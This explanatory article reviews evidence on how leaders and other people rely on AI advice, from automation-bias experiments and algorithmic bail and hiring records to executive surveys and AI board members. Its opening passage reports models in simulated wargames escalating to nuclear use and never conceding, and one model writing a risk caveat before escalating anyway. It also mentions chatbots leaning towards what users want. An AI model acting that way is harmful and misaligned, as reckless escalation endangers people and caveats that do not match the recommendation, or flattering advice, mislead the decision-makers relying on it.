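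No human players took part, so the games can't show that models escalate more than people would in the same position. Players in a game also know that nobody will die. The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would have terrible consequences, which may explain some of the aggression. Still, a good adviser to a losing government should at least consider a small concession, and these models never chose one in more than 300 turns.

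The effect of deadlines matters more for anyone who asks a model for advice. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them and losing every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that time pressure may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. But the change was large enough that a safety test without deadlines would have given a very misleading picture of the model.

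The models' written caveats were no protection either. In one turn, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack. A leader who reads such a caveat in a memo might reasonably assume that the recommendation already accounts for the risk. It is safer to ask what the model would recommend if the risk were twice as large, and to ask the whole question again without the deadline.

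## Experiments with correct and incorrect AI advice

In the BCG brand case the AI was very likely to be wrong, so the results can't show how well people tell good advice from bad. To measure that, researchers choose questions with known answers, give correct advice on some and incorrect advice on others, and count how often people follow each kind. Ideally they assign the advice at random. Otherwise the incorrect advice might fall mostly on hard questions, as it often does in everyday use, and researchers couldn't tell whether the advice or the difficulty caused the mistakes.

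The best experiments also include a group that gets no advice. Without this group, when people score low after wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether the advice misled them or they only lacked the help that correct advice would have given. Several well-known experiments have no such group.

### Simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with the help of a computer that monitored the instruments to people who flew without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events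 and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map never were.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, so students had six chances to make an omission error. It gave a wrong instruction on six others, which allowed up to six commission errors. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided score in the third row was calculated by subtraction from the published averages.

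| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students with only the instruments. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because it was right so often. If they had reacted the same way at any failure rate, the aid would have kept helping until it was wrong about 20% of the time.

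On average, the students thought that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. They seem to have known that it made mistakes and still not checked its instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

A second person didn't help either. In another experiment in the same report, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students who flew alone. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring the instruments, so they were as busy as most colleagues who might check an executive's work. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors but had no detectable effect on omission errors.

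### Doctors with flawed recommendations

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half were offered the model's unaltered recommendations, and the rest were offered versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

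Three doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or contradicted each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). This method rewards good reasoning even when the final diagnosis is wrong.

The doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

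These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect performance on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average, or 28 points on the main score. The share of correct first choices on those cases would have fallen to about 62%.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the 28-point gap between the groups may come from sound advice helping doctors. If doctors working alone would have scored 75% on the three cases, for example, sound advice would have raised their score by about 10 points and flawed advice would have lowered it by about 18. Only the 18 points would then be harm from over-reliance.

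Errors in the AI's advice still affected doctors in the trial, even though they had taken 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the advice. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. The same team later tested a behavioural nudge on 72 doctors, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

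In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people with and without AI on seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Participants with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

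In the first of three experiments, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they opened the chat on only about half the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates the harm. Many people give the model's wrong answer without any help, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. By the accuracy formula, people gave up about 31% of the right answers they would otherwise have given, close to the 29% for the BCG consultants who had training.

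Access to AI raised average confidence by 12 points (77%, compared with 65% for people without access), but it raised average accuracy by only about 5 points because the AI was wrong about half the time. People who had received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Another explanation is that participants reasonably expected ChatGPT to be good at short puzzles. The third experiment helps to distinguish between these explanations. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% among participants without payment or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling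 right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but they had only six puzzles with AI access to learn how often it failed. Payment and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Wrong advice lowered their performance by 19 points from that higher baseline, compared with 12 points for participants without payment or feedback. Few executives get this kind of feedback, let alone within seconds.

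In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether the advice was right or wrong. There was no reliable evidence that it made people less selective about which advice they followed.

### Biased hiring recommendations

Hiring is closer to a leader's work. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. According to the University of Washington, each participant saw five candidates for a job and picked three to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and memberships suggested that two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to hide the study's purpose.

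People chose candidates from the two racial groups equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, whichever group it was. When the recommendations were severely biased, naming candidates of only one race, people's choices matched them about 90% of the time.

This is a very high rate, but following the advice did not lower the quality of the people participants hired. They had to fill three places from four equally good candidates, and the recommendation gave them a way to break the tie. They might have resisted more if the AI had preferred a clearly worse candidate. The experiment is more worrying as a test of human review, because no single choice between equal candidates is a mistake, and a manager who checks each recommendation separately will find nothing wrong. Only someone who looks at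 many decisions together can see the bias.

### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. The study included about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

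Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a single score for their knowledge of, experience with and familiarity with AI. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

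The curve counts switches to both right and wrong advice, so it shows who changes their mind more often but not who is wrong to do so. Less switching among the most knowledgeable people could even be under-reliance. Participants also got only 2.65 of five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is also uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

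In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. (The study also reports lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, as shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right.) The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the AI adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

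West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but they also differed from the public in other ways. The academy selects its cadets, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with the public's 52%. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice performance. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference in that analysis, although the researchers used a linear method, which could have missed a curved relationship.

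Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This is probably a result of how they counted. The advice was right in roughly half the rounds, so rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean that people almost never accepted it. The figure seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

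### Whether expertise protects

Knowing the subject might protect people from incorrect AI advice better than knowing about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known test, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were given suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

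| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the advice was right, but very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating when it was wrong. Even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. The table doesn't report ratings made without advice, so some of the drop in accuracy may again come from the lack of correct advice rather than from being misled.

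*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers assessed brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. Each group's 30 readings seem to have come from only three people, so one expert swayed by the AI could have changed the result.

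Other studies suggest that experts are more vulnerable than this. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, cites the study in which skilled readers of mammograms missed more of the difficult cancers with computer assistance than without it. This group was only the best six of 50 readers, and if the researchers picked them for high scores on the same mammograms, some decline was likely with or without the computer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, adds that clinicians who read chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

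Professional pilots also made errors in simulated flights with automated aids. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect. Some pilots later falsely remembered seeing instrument readings that would have justified their actions. An executive's account of why a recommendation seemed right may be unreliable for the same reason.

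*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that earlier studies found better performance with AI support, so these results don't mean that radiologists should work without AI. An experiment that deliberately includes many errors in the AI's advice measures the harm from following bad suggestions, and a hospital has to weigh that harm against the cancers that good suggestions help to find.

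The studies suggest that experts resist wrong advice better than novices do, but usually not completely. Experts probably do best where they can quickly check the evidence, as with a mark on a scan. Much of a leader's expertise, however, concerns questions of degree, such as what a company is worth. Requarth describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents valued houses after seeing an asking price that the researchers had altered. The price influenced the agents as much as it influenced students, but the agents largely denied this, while the students admitted it. A chief executive who has read a model's valuation of a competitor may likewise be influenced by it and deny it.

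### Decision tasks and creation tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests that the type of task also matters. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Overall, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The shortfall came from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options and the combination did worse by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.44). In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations.

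The gain in creation tasks is uncertain. It is based on only 34 results, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.48. The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant, so the evidence that combinations of people and AI do relatively better at creation tasks is stronger than the evidence that they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone at those tasks.

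It mattered even more whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

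This may partly explain the difference between the two types of task. In their October 2026 update, which covers generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone did much better than people in decision tasks, while the two performed similarly in creation tasks. A decision task can therefore show both a large benefit from AI and a large loss from human interference.

The update also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments, because the studies differed in many other ways. Hardly anyone had tested such arrangements before; in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

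A conversation with an AI may work better than a single recommendation from it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who worked with a model interactively did better than people alone, while in a separate dataset on one-way advice, people gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. The study calls the improvement "synergy", but it compares the team with the person alone, an easier standard than the one Vaccaro and colleagues use. It also found that skill at solving problems alone and skill at working with an AI are only moderately related, so a company's best problem-solver won't necessarily be the best person to use the model.

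For the biologist, proposing hypotheses is a creation task and choosing one to test is a decision task. The review fits only loosely with the view that AI is more useful for finding ideas than for judging them, because a hypothesis can score well by the researchers' measure in a creation task and still be false. In the blind comparisons, AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which applies the 2024 review to research, also warns that a scientist and an AI can make the same errors.

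The "decisions" in these experiments often involve sorting reviews or images that have a known label, so the finding that people should often defer to a stronger AI may not carry over to a chief executive's decisions about acquisitions.

### From planted errors to leadership decisions

Researchers plant errors in these experiments far more often than most people meet them in practice. The advice was wrong on 12% of the events in the flight simulator, 30% of the later mammograms, and half of both the doctors' cases and the puzzles. Researchers need this many errors to get reliable results from short experiments. But the overall loss in an experiment depends on the error rate they chose, so it doesn't predict the loss in a real workplace. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the AI would have raised average accuracy as long as the AI was right on more than 36% of the puzzles, and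 a current model would be right on nearly all of them.

However, people may be more likely to follow an AI's errors when those errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong in half of all cases and people follow 30% of its errors. They then follow bad advice in 15% of cases. If a better model is wrong in only 2% of cases and people follow 80% of its errors, they follow bad advice in 1.6% of cases. The better model is preferable for routine work, but an executive who has come to trust it is more likely to follow a bad recommendation about a merger.

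The errors in these experiments may also be easier to detect than the ones executives face. Researchers have to plant mistakes that participants could in principle detect, such as an instruction that contradicts a gauge. When a model wrongly predicts whether an acquisition target's engineers will stay, the executive has no information at hand that contradicts it. The most similar case in these experiments is the set of harder aircraft, which completely hid one of the three identifying features. Participants couldn't always check the advice on these aircraft, and they switched their answers slightly more often.

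Unlike the participants, leaders usually have days or weeks rather than seconds to decide, more at stake than course credit, and colleagues whose job is to find problems. These advantages should help, although the pairs in the flight simulator suggest that a second person may not check.

Apart from the flight simulations, these experiments mainly tested commission errors, but a leader may be in more danger from what a memo leaves out. To test this, researchers could give three groups of executives the same file on an acquisition, which describes a lawsuit. One group would also get a complete AI memo, another would get an AI memo that omits the lawsuit, and the third would get only the file. The researchers could then count how many executives in each group found the lawsuit, without waiting years to see how the acquisition turned out.

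## How leaders use AI in practice

Nobody labels advice as right or wrong in everyday work, but a few employers and courts have kept records detailed enough for researchers to work out later whether people gained by overruling a computer's recommendations. These recommendations came from statistical models much simpler than a chatbot. In the two most detailed studies, people would usually have done better by overruling them less often.

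### Hiring managers and a test score

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of applicants' skills, personality and reactions to job situations. The test's developer rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier answers had related to later job performance. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

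The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This is valuable because the typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

The researchers then measured how often managers hired against the ratings. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job, and divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill, with four green applicants and four yellow ones. If the manager hires one of each, three greens go without a job, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made eight, the maximum, so the exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

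The average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Applicants whom a manager passed over for red applicants and then hired in a later month stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The exceptions also did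 not seem to bring in faster workers, although only six of the firms supplied output figures.

Nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions, so some doubt remains. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's own impressions may be more useful when the job is complex or involves teamwork. A test may therefore be no better than a chief executive at choosing a finance director.

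### Judges and a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 such judges in a large city in the eastern United States. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored defendants on factors such as age and previous arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

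A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge predicts well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge might release 80% of defendants, 18% of whom commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If 15% of that group would have committed misconduct, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by three percentage points.

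The judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. However, the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their records show roughly what happens when that whole group goes free. The researchers extrapolated from these records to estimate the algorithm's results.

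On average, overruling the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, which comes to roughly 750 extra cases of misconduct over the whole study. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better to choose their exceptions by tossing a coin.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An executive who rejects a sound acquisition because a rival's deal has just failed makes a similar mistake.

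Letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm would require identifying them reliably, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that, even though the judges handled about 600 cases each on average. Ten acquisitions are far too few for a company to tell whether an executive should be allowed to overrule an algorithm.

### How far these records apply to chatbots

Both studies point to under-reliance, since most people who rejected the advice would have done better to follow it more often. But the method could hardly have detected over-reliance, because when a judge follows a wrong recommendation, the judge and the algorithm make the same mistake, and comparing them shows no difference. Some judges may have followed the algorithm when they had good reasons to overrule it, and the comparison doesn't count those cases against them.

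Overruling the algorithm worked better in some other settings. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review that is mostly pessimistic about human corrections, cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that college students did better because their advisers added their own judgement to an algorithm's warnings. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. An adviser who talks to a student can learn about a sick parent or a second job. The bail judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five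 minutes, so they had less information to add.

An executive considering an acquisition is more like the adviser, with months of meetings to draw on. The AI also differs from the hiring test and the bail algorithm, which each answered one question. Their developers had many earlier cases with known outcomes, so people could measure how accurate the advice was before relying on it. A chatbot learns mostly from text and will answer almost any question, but there is no comparable record of how often the acquisitions it recommends succeed. The bail algorithm gives the same score to the same facts, whoever asks, while a chatbot's recommendation can change with the wording of the question and may lean towards what the executive seems to want.

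These studies give executives good reason to distrust the feeling that "this case is different" when a well-tested model predicts otherwise, but they don't justify deferring to a chatbot on a merger. A company with thousands of past cases of, say, late payments or staff turnover would do better to build a narrow model for those questions and reserve the chatbot for questions without such a history.

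*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on bail in which adding a recommendation to an algorithm's predictions changed judges' decisions, even though the predictions stayed the same. A chatbot will readily add a recommendation to an analysis, so an executive who wants only the analysis should ask it to leave the recommendation out.

### What executives say about trusting AI

No comparable records exist of how executives use chatbots, so most of the evidence is self-reported. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of other staff said they trusted AI more than their own judgement.

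The gap between leaders and other staff is far too large to be chance, but the gap between executives and managers could be. The survey included only 503 executives, so their figure has a margin of error of about four points. On this question, managers handed over at least as much mental effort to AI as executives did, although Charter's researchers wrote that executives do so "more than anyone". The executives also included vice presidents, owners and founders, so not all of them decide on mergers. The survey left out anyone who doesn't use AI, which probably makes leaders as a whole look more trusting of AI than they are.

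Executives were also more than twice as likely as workers to prefer AI to a knowledgeable colleague, according to *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (International Business Times, 2026). In *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, suggests this is because leaders mostly need summaries and general answers, which AI does well, while their staff deal with specific problems where its gaps show. If that is right, some of the difference in trust is reasonable, because the two groups are judging AI on different work. It would still be a problem if executives extended their trust in AI's summaries to its recommendations.

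In Charter's survey, 81% of executives said they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers, yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Both can be true, because people who check more will find more to doubt, and an executive can approve a doubtful analysis without having to defend it to a boss. Elliott thinks executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake, which is plausible, though the survey results reported so far don't test it. The ratio also doesn't show how common the habit is. If 5% of workers use output they doubt, about 17% of executives do, but if 25% of workers do, more than 80% of executives do.

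As Peck points out, the survey measured what executives say about trust, not whether they follow AI on important decisions. The Nvidia forecast experiment recorded how executives used AI advice, but only for one share price. Stated trust can be a poor measure of what people do. The students in the flight simulator underrated their automated aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

High trust in AI may be justified. The survey asked about work decisions in general, so a "yes" could come from someone who relies on AI appropriately for routine questions or someone who lets it choose a successor.

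Leaders may also rely on AI without knowing it, even if they never use it themselves, because colleagues can include a chatbot's advice in a memo without disclosing it. In the same survey, 36% of AI users said they had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client.

### Surveys from companies that sell software

Software companies, which benefit if executives believe everyone else already relies on AI, have published more dramatic figures. Batchelder cites research from SAP, which sells business software, on executives' trust in AI's business advice. WalkMe, which sells tools that help staff use software, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees at large companies, as reported in Automation Magazine's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026 reveals a widening trust gap*. Confluent, a data company owned by IBM, commissioned a survey of 200 British business leaders in the second half of 2025,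 according to CMOtech UK.

| Survey | What leaders said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2026 | They trust AI more than their own judgement | 32.8% |
| Confluent, 2025 | They rely more on AI than on colleagues' advice | 46% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | They trust AI for complex, business-critical decisions | 61% |
| SAP, 2025 | They trust AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice | 74% |

The survey questions differ too much for an average of the answers, or a trend across them, to be meaningful. For example, someone can trust AI for an important decision, as in WalkMe's survey, and still trust their own judgement more.

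Confluent's survey also shows how a claim can become broader as people repeat it. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports that 62% of bosses in British businesses that had already adopted AI said they used it to make most of their decisions. By October 2026, a Confluent director was citing the figure in a newspaper commentary. EconoTimes' summary of the commentary, *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions* (2026), applies it to "executives" without further qualification. The original claim is also hard to interpret, because "using AI to make a decision" could mean anything from having it shorten a document to following its recommendation.

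In the same survey, 70% of leaders said they second-guess their own judgement when AI disagrees. Reconsidering after a disagreement is what a careful person does, and the survey couldn't measure whether it led to over-reliance. The survey also found that 91% of leaders said real-time information would make them more confident, which favours the company behind the survey because it sells real-time data systems.

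SAS, another software company, commissioned a survey that asked 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries why they overrule AI. *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports that their main reason was that the AI hadn't explained its answer well enough, which they gave more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. If these self-reports are accurate, a more fluent explanation would make leaders overrule AI less often, even if its advice were no better. That would be bad in cases like the BCG brand exercise, where the wrong recommendations written with AI were also very persuasive.

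### What company boards do with AI

A board of directors is meant to question executives' decisions, so its use of AI could either catch errors or add to them. For now boards mostly use it to summarise papers and tidy minutes, according to Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes her and describes more ambitious uses. Lloyds Banking Group has an AI agent that helps executives and directors plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. Some executives rehearse difficult discussions with digital replicas of their colleagues. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal.

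Asking AI to argue against a deal is probably the safest of these uses. The directors still have to judge each objection, but a weak one takes only a few minutes to consider and a strong one might save the company. This resembles the biologist's use of AI to search for ideas. It may also spare people from having to attack a colleague's favourite project.

AI summaries carry a greater risk of omission errors, even though they look harmless. The risk is higher if management used the same model to write the board paper, because the model may miss the same problem both times. McEnteggart knows a director who now asks questions they would never have asked before. That is encouraging, but nobody has counted how many questions directors have stopped asking.

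Birchall reports that boards often use AI without a formal policy. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Such a review is only a step towards a policy. A useful policy would at least cover which papers directors may give to a chatbot and whether they must read the originals.

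Some enthusiasm for AI directors has little to do with better decisions. One chief executive told Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, half in jest that he would immediately replace a couple of his board members with AI, and added, "I want to make them nervous." Because a board supervises the chief executive, a company loses some of that supervision if the chief executive can choose an AI director, and perhaps its instructions, however capable the software is.

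In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI called SKAI a voting seat on its board. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. McEnteggart objects that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law. A human director who votes for a reckless investment risks being sued or removed, but if SKAI votes for one, the people who built or configured it didn't cast the vote.

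### Political leaders

A vote is an unusually clear case of an AI making a decision. Political leaders and their staff can also use a chatbot for research or drafting, and it is easy to confuse that help with a decision by the AI when only a photograph or a short statement is public.

In November 2026 the *Mail on Sunday* published photographs that appeared to show an aide to British Prime Minister Andy Burnham consulting ChatGPT on a train before Burnham spoke to Welsh Labour in Cardiff. The newspaper said the aide wanted to make the speech more emotive. Downing Street replied that the aide had asked for comments on a finished draft and that the speech contained none of ChatGPT's suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). A spokesperson said Burnham writes most of his own speeches but did not say who wrote this one.

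By the newspaper's own account, the aide was looking for better phrases, and nothing in it suggests that ChatGPT influenced a policy. Asking a colleague on the train for the same help would not have made the news. The more practical lesson may be about secrecy, since a fellow passenger could photograph the screen. The photographs would have mattered much more if the aide had been asking about a negotiation.

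Researching a question with AI raises a different problem when a leader uses the result in public. In October 2026 Lee Jung-woo, a journalist at the South Korean news service AJP, asked Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, for an article he was preparing, whether researching a legal question with a chatbot differs in principle from publicly displaying its answer to support a political argument. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replies that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check the sources and the interpretation.

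By that standard, openly showing a chatbot's answer is better than passing it off as one's own view. But a president who privately asks a chatbot about the constitution can give the answer to lawyers, who may find that it omits an important ruling. A president who displays the answer in public is using it as an authority, although a chatbot has no legal standing and might have answered differently if the question were worded another way. Publishing the exact question with the answer would let others test whether the wording affected it.

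### Who answers for the decision

Leaders have always depended on other people's work. A president doesn't read every court ruling, and a chief executive doesn't personally calculate what an acquisition target is worth. Both consult staff, and nobody thinks they have given up their role by doing so. One can argue that if the leader remains responsible for the decision, it makes no difference whether the advice came from a person or a chatbot.

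Bryson accepts much of this comparison. She points out that anyone can look up a source, whether a chatbot or a person named it, and see if it supports the claim. When she can't easily get what she wants from one model, she tries several independent ones, preferably from different countries, just as she asks people from several academic backgrounds about a hard problem.

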